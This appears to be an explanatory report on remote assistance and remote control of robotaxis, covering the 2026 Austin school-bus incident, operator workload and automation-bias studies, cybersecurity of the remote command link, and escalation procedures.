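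Linkov and Vanžura (2021) point out in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* that remote staff can't feel the slope of the road or the car's speed. Even good video is an imperfect substitute for being there. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which people watching remote video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to watch eight driving videos and, when each one stopped, to describe what was happening and what could happen next. This task is closer to a remote assistant's job than a memory test is, because the assistant also has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene.

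According to *Still Not Solved*, a review of interfaces for controlling robots remotely, a camera on the robot gives more detail, while an outside view gives a better sense of where the robot is. A robotaxi has no camera filming it from above, so its overhead view has to be reconstructed from sensor data and maps. If the vehicle's software has missed a pedestrian, a reconstruction based on that software's detections will leave the pedestrian out too. An assistant therefore also needs the camera images to check for such errors.

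### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law required, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

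After the Waymo car stopped, three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

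The Waymo car had been behaving correctly until it received the answer. The investigators have not determined why the agent gave it, and their preliminary report leaves several important points open:

- which camera views the agent had, how clear they were, and whether they were live video or still images
- whether passing cars blocked the agent's view of the lights or stop arms
- how long the agent looked, and whether the agent could replay the previous few seconds
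- whether the agent could answer "unsure"
- whether the agent knew that "No" would send the car past the bus
- how the ADS had classified the bus, and what it would have done without an answer

The other drivers may also have influenced the agent. Four cars had passed the bus before the agent answered, which could suggest to someone with a poor view that the bus wasn't loading. This is speculation, but it would be a good reason to show agents a close-up of the bus as well as the traffic around it.

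Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars could pass stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to make way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The recall report attributes the behaviour to the software alone, whereas in January the car moved off after a person answered its query. Even if the software correctly waits for school buses, a car can still pass one if a person's mistaken answer is enough to end the wait.

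The NTSB began looking into another incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). These totals don't separate remote agents' mistakes from the software's, so the agent's error in January could be rare or part of a pattern.

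Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Koopman also expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the open questions about the agent's screen may not be answered until 2027 or later.

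### The red light in San Francisco

The earlier case in which a remote assistant mistook a red light for green happened in January 2024. Koopman, relying on a Forbes article, reports in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that a moped rider who had a green light fell and slid as the Waymo car entered the junction, presumably in reaction to the car.

In both San Francisco and Austin, a person wrongly told the car that a signal did not require it to stop, and the car went ahead. These two cases can't show how often remote staff make this mistake, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar questions they answered correctly.

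Koopman lists other judgements that a remote assistant may have to make, each of which needs different evidence. The assistant needs moving video to interpret the gestures of someone directing traffic, and has to know who arrived first to decide whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge. After a crash, the assistant needs to see beneath the car to decide whether it can move without hurting a pedestrian. A single standard screen is unlikely to suit all of these judgements.

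### Yes, no or unsure

The prompt in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off, so even a correct "No" would not have clearly indicated to the car what the agent had seen.

A better prompt would contain a question about one observable thing and the evidence for it. The next table compares a generic yes-or-no prompt with a possible alternative. Neither column describes Waymo's actual screen.

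| | Narrow question | Question with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Is this a school bus with active signals? | Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out? |
| Evidence | A general view from the car | A close-up of the bus, with the last ten seconds of video and the time of the newest image |
| Consequence | Not stated | "If you answer no, the car will drive past the bus" |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | Yes, no or unsure |
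| When the agent can't tell | The agent guesses | The car waits while the agent gets another view |

The "unsure" option matters because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the signals are off, *H* the harm of passing a bus that is loading, and *D* the cost of waiting unnecessarily. The car should go only if

(1 − *p*)*H* < *pD*.

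If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, an agent has to be more than 99.9% sure that the bus's signals are off before telling the car to pass. An agent who is only 90% sure would naturally answer "No" to a yes-or-no question about whether the signals are on, even though 90% is far too low to justify passing. A third option, such as "Not sure", lets the agent report the doubt.

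A narrow question is quick to read, and the company can easily check the answer afterwards. Agents given a third option, "unsure", might also overuse it to avoid blame, leaving cars standing in traffic. Waiting is a reasonable default beside a school bus, but not on a railway crossing, where "unsure" should lead to an immediate call for help. Too much evidence can also be a problem. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a study of a public-transport control centre with six monitors, some of the suggested improvements concerned overwhelming amounts of information.

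### How long an answer takes

Schrank and colleagues tested a remote-assistance workplace with seven screens. The top row showed video from the vehicle. The screens below showed the vehicle's technical state, a list of requests and a map. The operator gave commands on a touchscreen. The researchers analysed data from 34 participants aged 23 to 31, who had the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires of a technical supervisor.

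The participants helped simulated shuttle buses with three problems. In one, a puddle reflecting nearby buildings had confused the vehicle, and the operator had to give it clearance to continue. In another, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the operator had to plot a path around it. In the third, the road was closed, and the operator had to choose another route. On some trials, participants also did a second task, which simulated other work such as a request from a second vehicle. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version).

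| Average result | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to clear the puddle | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Time to plot a path | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Time to choose a route | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 21 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness, from −5 to 13 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

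The memory task didn't significantly change how fast people accepted requests. People took longer to resolve requests with the harder version than with the easier one, but neither time differed significantly from the time without a memory task. But everyone did the trials without a memory task first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown. Workload rose with each increase in memory demand, and situation awareness fell with the harder version. Schrank and colleagues suggest having someone else do jobs such as talking to passengers.

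The experiment measured how efficiently people gave help, not how well they checked a decision. The screen suggested an action, such as "Give Clearance", and refusing was never the right answer, so someone who cleared the vehicle without looking at the puddle would only have got a faster time. Participants also rated their own situation awareness, and someone who had misread the scene could still have given a high rating.

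Accepting and clearing the puddle request took about 40 seconds. At that pace, Waymo's agents would have had almost no spare time if its cars had needed help as often as Cruise's once did. A company can shorten the process with a better screen or a narrower question, but if it hurries its staff instead, they may stop checking.

### Several vehicles at once

To test simultaneous requests, Colley and colleagues asked 23 people aged 18 to 28, none with experience of remote control, to guide simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. Between one and four vehicles requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. Depending on the trial, they drew a path with the mouse, clicked a series of points, or chose from paths the system suggested.

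Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one vehicle to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests and left vehicles waiting longer. They could handle four vehicles, but performance got worse well before that. For example, the vehicles drifted further from the middle of the lane as soon as participants had two.

Choosing a suggested path was the easiest method, with an average workload of 6.1, compared with 8.0 for clicking points and 9.7 for drawing. It also produced the steadiest driving. Part of the advantage came from needing fewer inputs. At the standard zoom, each vehicle needed at least three choices of path or ten drawn sections. With four vehicles, that meant one input every ten seconds for choosing and one every three seconds for drawing. The people who drew paths may have missed requests because they didn't have time to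 move the mouse, even if they understood every scene.

Participants could see one vehicle in the main window and another in a side window. When several vehicles needed help, participants spent over a quarter of their looking time on the side window and very little on the list of requests. One participant wanted the main window to switch automatically to the most urgent case after a short warning. That could help with a vehicle stuck on a fast road, but an unexpected switch could lead an operator to answer a question about the wrong vehicle. The vehicle's name and location should therefore appear beside the answer buttons.

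These results don't show how many vehicles one person can safely handle. The simulation had no communication delay, the vehicles avoided collisions by themselves, and the researchers didn't measure whether people would reject a dangerous path. Handling four simultaneous requests also differs from handling four vehicles that each need help occasionally. In another project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. They complained that they couldn't see all around the truck or tell when it could drive itself again.

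### Automation bias

Suggested paths save time, but they may encourage people to agree too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A remote assistant might approve a path that cuts across a cycle lane, or overlook a cyclist because the screen shows no box around them.

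How often people defer to incorrect AI advice depends on the people and the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, people abandoned their own answer for incorrect AI advice in about 4% to 9% of cases, depending on the sample. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found little or none. Many of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly.

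Remote assistants are trained and doing their real job, which should help. But if they answer one short question after another under time pressure, their work may be more like the online tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work. Rejecting a vehicle's plan should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

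Automation bias does not obviously explain the Austin incident. The car had stopped and was waiting, so the agent's "No" overruled what the car was doing. Automation bias would fit only if the screen had suggested that the signals were off. A poor view, a hurried look or the double question could explain the mistake just as well.

### Whether explanations help

Explaining the vehicle's reasoning to an operator may not reduce automation bias, even though it lets the operator look for flaws. In a 2021 study described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

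*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. The most useful explanation for a remote assistant is probably a pointer to evidence that could prove the vehicle wrong. For example, if the vehicle displays the message "The lorry is parked, so the path is clear", the assistant gets a conclusion and a reason but no way to check them, whereas a close-up of the lorry's empty cab would help the assistant check whether it is parked.

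Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same paper. The screen could still show the vehicle's interpretation, but only after showing the video and asking the assistant whether the lights are flashing. If the assistant's answer differs from the vehicle's interpretation, the car stays where it is while someone checks again. This would add a few seconds, which is usually acceptable when the car is stopped. It would work less well for checking a long path, because the assistant would have to plan the path from scratch.

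### Lessons from drone operations

Research on drones measures more directly whether people can tell good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uninhabited air, land or water vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. The students saw how the software weighed speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and for half the missions they also saw its calculations and their projected effects.

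The extra detail made the students faster and more accurate, and they reported less workload. These results are better than those for explanations in general, perhaps because the students could check the calculations against the map. But in two earlier experiments by members of the same team, the benefit came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting incorrect advice. In another experiment the team cites, more detail made people worse at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

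An operator's overall accuracy can improve while safety gets worse. Suppose a more detailed screen raises acceptance of the software's correct advice from 80% to 90%, and of its incorrect advice from 30% to 40%. If the advice is right 75% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but the operator also accepts a third more of the software's mistakes. For a robotaxi, one of those mistakes could matter more than hundreds of unnecessary refusals.

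Some of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall benefit. When the software was less confident, they rejected more of its incorrect advice but also more of its correct advice, and took longer to decide. Pilots in an earlier study of ice on aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they saw how confident the system was, but many of them simply disagreed whenever its confidence was low. Remote assistants who see a confidence percentage could do the same. Showing what the vehicle is uncertain about, such as "stop arm partly hidden", would be more useful because the assistant would know where to look.

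*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of recommendations separately from the effect of the information behind them. In the study, 142 students each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate, but made them worse at spotting errors in the system's information. They apparently examined the information more closely when they had to make the choice themselves. However, the extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation, so removing recommendations wasn't a complete solution.

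The comparison with robotaxis has limits. These students compared numbers on a map, and each mission had one best answer, while a remote assistant must interpret moving images of people who may do something unexpected. The software in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, often enough to keep people suspicious, whereas remote assistants may rarely see the software make a mistake. Gegoff and colleagues told their students after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. A remote assistant who wrongly clears a car to proceed may not find out unless it crashes or somebody complains, so the company would have to review the recordings and tell them.

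## When the override itself is attacked

A remote assistant's check of a plan, however careful, depends on the equipment that connects the assistant to the vehicle. If that connection lets the assistant stop or steer the vehicle, an intruder could use it to do the same. An attacker could also show the assistant a false picture, or disable the connection so that a stop command doesn't arrive when it is needed.

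Carmakers have mostly managed this risk by letting very little from outside affect how a car drives. Stuttard, Forrest and colleagues (2022) point out in *Review of cyber security best practices for inclusion in CAV safety cases* that remote operation rules this out because it depends on safety-critical input from outside the car. They expect remote monitoring, assistance and driving to be vulnerable to much the same attacks, though with different consequences. For example, a forged answer from remote assistance might send a waiting car past a school bus, and forged steering commands could put it into oncoming traffic.

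### The link is lost

The car may be unable to distinguish deliberate interference from a tunnel or a network fault, because the messages stop in all three cases. The right response depends on who was driving. If the ADS was driving and only occasionally requested help, it can carry on to a safe stopping place. If a person was driving remotely, they can no longer control the car, so it has to stop itself.

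The car also needs a limit on how long the connection can drop before it counts as lost. *A Physics-Based Context-Aware Approach for Anomaly Detection in Teleoperated Driving Operations* (Ghosh, Zaboli and colleagues, 2024) reports that no standard yet sets the connection quality that remote driving needs. It cites experiments that suggest a delay of 250 ms, varying by less than 150 ms, as an initial requirement. If every brief gap counted as a lost link, the car would keep stopping unnecessarily, but if it waited three seconds at 25 mph, it would travel 34 m with nobody driving before it began to brake.

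*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a reliable link is almost impossible to guarantee, so where a remotely operated vehicle may drive should depend on its ability to reach safety without remote help. By that reasoning, a car that can only brake in its lane might be acceptable on a quiet street but not on a motorway. NIST's *Teleoperation Expanding the Solution Space for Automated Driving* notes that warning time matters too. A car that detects a worsening connection can slow down before the connection fails.

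Stopping at once whenever the link drops also allows anyone who can interrupt the link to stop the car, and possibly every car nearby.

Remote staff can't do anything through a dead link, but they can telephone the passenger, warn the police and send someone to the vehicle. A person in the car can press a stop button or take the wheel, if these controls work without the network.

### The operator sees false data

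An attacker might alter the video or other sensor data on its way to the remote operator. The operator could then approve a path through a pedestrian who isn't on the screen, or order a stop for an obstacle that doesn't exist.

*Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) examines how to protect commands and video without much computing. Encrypting the commands sent to the vehicle takes little computing because they contain little data, but encrypting all the video could take a lot and add to the delay. Zhang and colleagues instead put a small encrypted marker on the video frames, containing a secret, a sequence number, the time and the vehicle's location. The control centre can use it to detect frames that are late, out of order or from the wrong place.

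They ran the system on a real drive and used the markers to calculate each frame's delay. This showed that the marking could run alongside live video, but it didn't test how many false images the system would catch. Markers also can't help if the data are false before the vehicle marks them, for instance because something has deceived the camera.

An operator who suspects the video is false can compare it with a source outside that feed, such as a passenger's description over the telephone. If the two disagree, the operator should keep a stopped vehicle where it is or ask a moving one to pull over. The vehicle also checks any path the operator suggests, which protects a pedestrian missing from the video if the attack affects only the video link. The vehicle and the operator may make the same mistake if the sensors themselves are deceived.

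### Someone forges a command

At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said of the company's cars, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that his statement does not establish whether the guidance channel is secure. If an attacker had forged the agent's "No" about the school bus in Austin, it could have had the same effect as the real answer.

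The genuine operator may be the first to notice a forged command, but only if the screen shows the commands the car has received as well as those the operator has sent. If the screen shows a command that nobody at the desk sent, the operator can end the session and ask security staff to cancel the credentials. A passenger's stop button should keep working throughout.

The vehicle should discard and report any command it can't verify. If the ADS was driving, it should continue. If a person was driving remotely, the vehicle should keep following the genuine commands, or treat the link as lost if it can't tell which are genuine. It shouldn't make an emergency stop every time it receives an invalid message, because an attacker could then stop it without a valid command.

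### An authorised person errs or means harm

Zhang and colleagues include a disgruntled employee among the possible attackers. The car can't distinguish this person's command from an honest mistake. Both come from an authorized workstation with valid credentials, so better passwords and encryption don't help with either.

A colleague or supervisor may be able to cancel the order. The vehicle then needs a rule for conflicting commands. Following the more cautious one would usually be safest, so an order to stay put would override an order to move. The vehicle should also check the command against its sensors and record who sent it, which may deter an employee who expects to be caught.

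### Defences and what they cost

Stuttard and colleagues reviewed 12 papers and counted 68 mentions of defences. The most common were encryption, authentication, intrusion detection, and checks based on timing or on the signal itself. They treat frequent mention as a sign of good practice, but the count shows which defences researchers recommend, not how well those defences work. The experts they interviewed put most weight on designing systems to be secure from the start and resilient to attack.

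Authentication establishes who sent a command. For a stop order, it could work like this:

1. The control centre writes a message containing the order, the vehicle's identity, a serial number and an expiry time.
2. It adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
3. The vehicle checks that the signature is valid, the message is meant for it, the serial number is new and the time hasn't run out.
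4. The vehicle carries out the order and sends back a confirmation.

The expiry time should depend on the command. A steering correction that arrives a second late may be dangerous, but an equally late stop order is usually still worth obeying. Standards for communication between vehicles recommend signatures of this kind, but Ghosh and colleagues note that most trials have taken place on test beds or in simulation. The checks will also make the vehicle reject a genuine stop if its clock is wrong or a key has expired.

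An authenticated stop command is useless if the computer that should carry it out has frozen or is under an attacker's control, so the stop path, like an electronic brake pedal, has to be independent of that computer. On a bend, it also needs some control of the steering or a stopping trajectory stored in advance. If it is to receive remote orders, it needs its own receiver and keys, since a shared receiver could fail or be compromised along with the main system. Each extra receiver gives attackers another possible way in, so the stop path should accept as few kinds of message as possible.

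A company can also limit what anyone can do remotely. If staff can only slow or stop a car, an intruder who gets into their system can't steer it into somebody. Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2024 that California allowed a remote operator to order a vehicle into a minimal risk condition, while Arizona allowed one to direct its movement. But staff who can only slow or stop a car can't move one that has stopped on a railway crossing. A compromise is to allow remote movement only at low speed, as Tesla does with its 10 mph limit.

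Orders that affect many vehicles need a second approval, because one mistake or one stolen password could otherwise stop an entire fleet. The approver should have separate credentials and, if possible, a separate source of information about the situation. The system should treat a rapid series of single-vehicle orders as a fleet-wide order, because otherwise someone could avoid the second approval by sending orders to one vehicle at a time. The approver must already be on duty, since California's two-minute limit for clearing a closed area leaves no time to find one.

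Finally, someone at the vehicle needs a control that works without a network. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that in many incidents first responders had to get remote help or disable the self-driving system by hand. If the company's servers are down, responders can only disable it by hand, so the control must work without authorization from a server.

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
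|---|---|---|
| Authenticated, time-limited commands | Managing keys and clocks; some genuine commands fail | Lost links, false video, authorised staff |
| Independent stop path | Extra hardware and testing | A forged or malicious stop; a remote stop over a lost link |
| Remote powers limited to slowing and stopping | Staff can't move a stranded vehicle | A stop in a dangerous place; a lost link |
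| Onboard checks on commands | Some safe commands are refused | Hazards the sensors miss and facts the car can't check |
| Second approval for fleet-wide orders | Delay and extra staff | Attacks on one vehicle; two approvers misled by the same data |
| Manual control without a network | Controls that the wrong person might also use | An empty vehicle that is still moving |

### Onboard checks on remote commands

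Of these defences, only an onboard check examines what a command would do. The vehicle predicts where the command would take it over the next few seconds and compares that path with the objects its sensors have detected. If they conflict, it can brake harder, steer less sharply or refuse to move. In *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021), for example, an onboard controller alters the remote driver's steering and speed commands to avoid a collision.

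The check is much faster than a remote driver. At 10 mph, a remote driver with a round-trip delay of 500 ms needs about 10 m to react and stop. A computer in the car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs just over 2 m. The check gives the same protection whether the remote driver was slow, mistaken or malicious, and whether the command was genuine or forged.

Researchers from Purdue and the University of Michigan have developed a check that detects dangerous remote manoeuvres and overrides them before a crash, according to Tech Briefs' *The New Safety Net for Human-Assisted AVs*. It is meant to handle delay, operator error and cyberattacks. The researchers also add data from nearby vehicles and roadside sensors, which lets the system detect more and reduces delay. Tech Briefs calls the result "dramatically safer" but gives no figures. Judging that claim would require knowing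 how many dangerous commands the system stopped and how many safe ones it blocked.

Zhang and colleagues at Minnesota, Michigan and Purdue tested a related check. Their software predicts how a normal vehicle would move and compares the prediction with what roadside equipment observes. In real-time tests, it was 96% accurate for attacks that interfere with timing and 92.86% accurate for attacks on messages between vehicles and their surroundings, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). For the timing attacks, it gave an average of 1.4 seconds' early warning.

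A car at 25 mph travels about 16 m in 1.4 seconds. Automatic braking at 7 m/s² could stop it within 9 m, but a remote supervisor who needs ten seconds couldn't help. False alarms could also be a problem, because attacks are rare. If, for illustration, one vehicle in 10,000 were under attack and 4% of normal vehicles triggered the alarm, there would be about 400 false alarms for every real attack. Because the software monitors vehicles from the roadside, these results don't show how well a car could evaluate a remote driver's commands.

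Ghosh and colleagues designed a check for remotely driven delivery vans. It compares each steering command at a junction with the planned route, so a left turn where the route goes straight on raises an alarm, as does a turn at the wrong time. Another part compares the van's movement with the usual pattern for a left turn, right turn or U-turn, which could reveal a van that turns the right way but swings too wide.

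The researchers created the test attacks by adding false steering data to recordings of real drives, and they describe the results as preliminary. The method relies on the planned route being correct. A detour could also look like an attack, so the design includes a way to allow for known disruptions such as road closures. The method would do little about a van that follows its route but fails to brake for a pedestrian, so it would need to work alongside a collision check.

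An onboard check is limited to what the car's sensors detect. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the software had lost track of the woman under the car, so a check that relied on the same software would presumably have allowed the movement that dragged her.

### Who has the last word

Onboard checks that can block a dangerous command can also block a correct one, which raises the question of whether the human or the vehicle should have final authority. One view is that a human command must always prevail, because people are responsible for the vehicle and its judgement may be what has gone wrong. Factory practice supports this view, since an emergency stop overrides everything else a machine is doing. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Britain's code of practice for trials likewise lets a remote safety operator override the vehicle if necessary.

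The opposing view is that a vehicle should refuse a command it detects is dangerous. *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that remote drivers may give improper commands because they have less situation awareness, and that their information and commands arrive late. The car has newer information about its immediate surroundings. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* therefore gives the onboard controller final authority.

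*Guiding, not Driving* (2025) argues that the operator and the vehicle should each be able to override the other in some situations. In one of its examples, a vehicle is blocked by a shadow. An operator who can see that it is only a shadow should be able to send the vehicle on, but a vehicle that detects a cyclist the operator has missed should be able to stay put.

The rule that humans must prevail also has a practical weakness. The vehicle receives only a message that appears to come from a remote person, so under the rule it must obey any message that passes the authentication check, including one sent with stolen credentials.

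Suppose an intruder sends a convincing stop order to a car in the middle lane of a motorway. If the car must obey immediately, it stops in live traffic, and if it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it. If the car is allowed to refuse dangerous commands, it drives on safely, but it might also refuse a genuine stop order, because stopping in the middle lane nearly always looks dangerous.

Now suppose the stop order is genuine but the vehicle is faulty. It has been driving past its stops, and a sensor fault makes it detect a nonexistent lorry close behind. If it is allowed to refuse the order, it calculates that braking would cause a crash and keeps going. Requiring it to obey works better here, provided the order reaches the brakes by a path that doesn't depend on the faulty computer.

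Neither rule passes both tests, but the vehicle can be required to stop and still have discretion over how. For example, it might have 20 seconds to find a better place to stop before the independent path begins to brake. At 65 mph, that gives it about 580 m to reach the shoulder, followed by 141 m of braking at 3 m/s². A car that received the forged order would then usually stop on the shoulder, and the faulty car would stop within about 720 m even if it ignored the order.

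Twenty seconds is far too long if a faulty car is heading towards a crowd, so the company also needs an order that stops a car immediately. An intruder who forged that order could still leave a car standing in a motorway lane. The company could limit the harm by making the braking gentle and restricting the order to one vehicle at a time. Some risk would remain, but accepting it seems better than building vehicles that nobody can stop.

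Commands to move are different because a stationary car that obeys a bad one may hit somebody, while refusing usually causes a delay. The car should therefore be able to refuse even a genuine command to move. If standing still is more dangerous than moving, as on a railway crossing, someone at the scene may need a way to overrule the refusal after checking around the car.

A separate monitor could help decide how far to trust the car's judgement. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a "dependability cage", an onboard system that continuously monitors the vehicle and allows decisions and control to be transferred to a remote safety operator. If the monitor detected conflicting sensor readings about the lorry, for instance, the car could lose its 20 seconds of discretion.

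Attackers can target the transfer of authority itself. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) considers robots that take control when their operator seems impaired, and says that an attacker must not be able to trigger this transfer to remove the human, and that the operator must be able to take control back. The same requirements make sense for cars. If a car ignored all remote staff after receiving several suspicious commands, an attacker could send such commands to shut out the real operator. It would be safer to block only commands to move, keep the stop path open, and restore the operator's other powers after a new identity check.

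### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

UN Regulation 155, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition of selling vehicles in the countries that apply it, 54 by Ghosh and colleagues' count. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, so the rule doesn't bind American robotaxi services at home.

The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and handle risks over a vehicle's life. It must then show that it has assessed and reduced the risks for each type of vehicle. The vehicles need measures to detect and prevent attacks and to provide data for investigating them. The manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks, respond to them, and report to the authorities at least once a year. An annex lists threats to consider, including forged messages, interrupted service and staff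 who abuse their privileges.

ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard that manufacturers often use to help meet the regulation, sets out a process without prescribing particular technologies. Engineers list what needs protecting, such as the steering command, and describe how an attack on it could cause harm. They rate the harm to safety, finances, operations and privacy, and the feasibility of the attack. They use these ratings to determine the level of risk, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept it. Ghosh and colleagues drew on the standard's feasibility factors when modelling their attack on remotely driven delivery vans. They rated the risk as high once such vehicles are widespread on public roads, but acknowledged that their harm rating was subjective.

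Both documents describe in some detail how organisations should respond. The regulation requires the manufacturer to deal with threats within a reasonable time, and the standard calls for an incident response plan with assigned responsibilities. Neither specifies what a driver or remote operator should see during an attack, how quickly that person must be able to act, or whose command prevails. A manufacturer could count a driver's intervention among its defences without testing whether drivers notice the problem and respond in time. The standard also covers only the vehicle and its interfaces, so it excludes the remote operator's desk, although engineers can consider the desk as a source of threats.

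Research on automatic responses to attacks has a similar gap. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that most work separates detecting an attack from controlling the vehicle, offers only a few fixed responses, or lacks a strategy for involving people. A car built on such work might detect and log a forged command without telling the passenger or the remote operator.

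## Escalation from one vehicle to a fleet emergency

A remote assistant who can't solve a car's problem has to pass it to someone with more authority, information or means to act. This is escalation, and a company has to settle its parts in advance:

- The trigger is the event that obliges someone to pass the problem on, such as a collision or a request that has gone unanswered for a minute.
- The recipient is a particular person or desk that is on duty at the time.
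- The information passed on includes where the vehicle is, what has happened, whether anyone is hurt and what people have already tried.
- The time limit determines when the problem moves up again if nobody has responded.
- The authority transferred is what the recipient may now do, and what the previous person may no longer do.
- The condition for return to service is what has to be true before the car, or the fleet, carries passengers again.

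A gap in any of these can cause harm. For example, if the transfer of authority is unclear, a remote agent might send a car to the kerb while a firefighter is kneeling beside the car.

### From a vehicle alert to a fleet suspension

The ladder below is an illustration for a robotaxi company, with invented time limits.

| Who tells whom | Trigger | Information | Time limit | What the recipient may do | Return to service |
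|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle to remote agent | The car is unsure or has stopped | Location, live video, the question | 30 seconds to answer | Answer, or order a stop | The car continues its trip |
| Agent to incident team | A collision, a passenger's alarm, or a problem the agent can't solve | The same, plus recent video and what the agent tried | 1 minute to take the case | Hold or move the car, send staff | Staff have checked the car |
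| Agent or incident team to emergency services | Injury, fire or immediate danger | Exact place, injuries, how to disable the car | Call at once | Immobilise or move the car, close the road | The officer in charge releases it |
| Incident team to fleet manager | Several cars with the same fault, or a growing queue | Number and location of affected cars, suspected cause | 2 minutes to decide | Stop new trips, park the fleet | The cause is under control, and a small group of cars has run safely |

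If each step takes the maximum time allowed, a problem reaches the fleet manager after a minute and a half, and the manager decides what to do two minutes later. A runaway car at 30 mph would cover 2.8 km in those three and a half minutes, so the agent must be able to order a stop before passing the problem on.

People also need a way to skip the early steps of escalation. If a passenger or police officer calls to report a runaway vehicle, the call should go straight to the incident team instead of waiting behind questions about parked lorries.

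### The Santa Monica collision

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 led to a short escalation. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near a primary school when a nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

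A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived.

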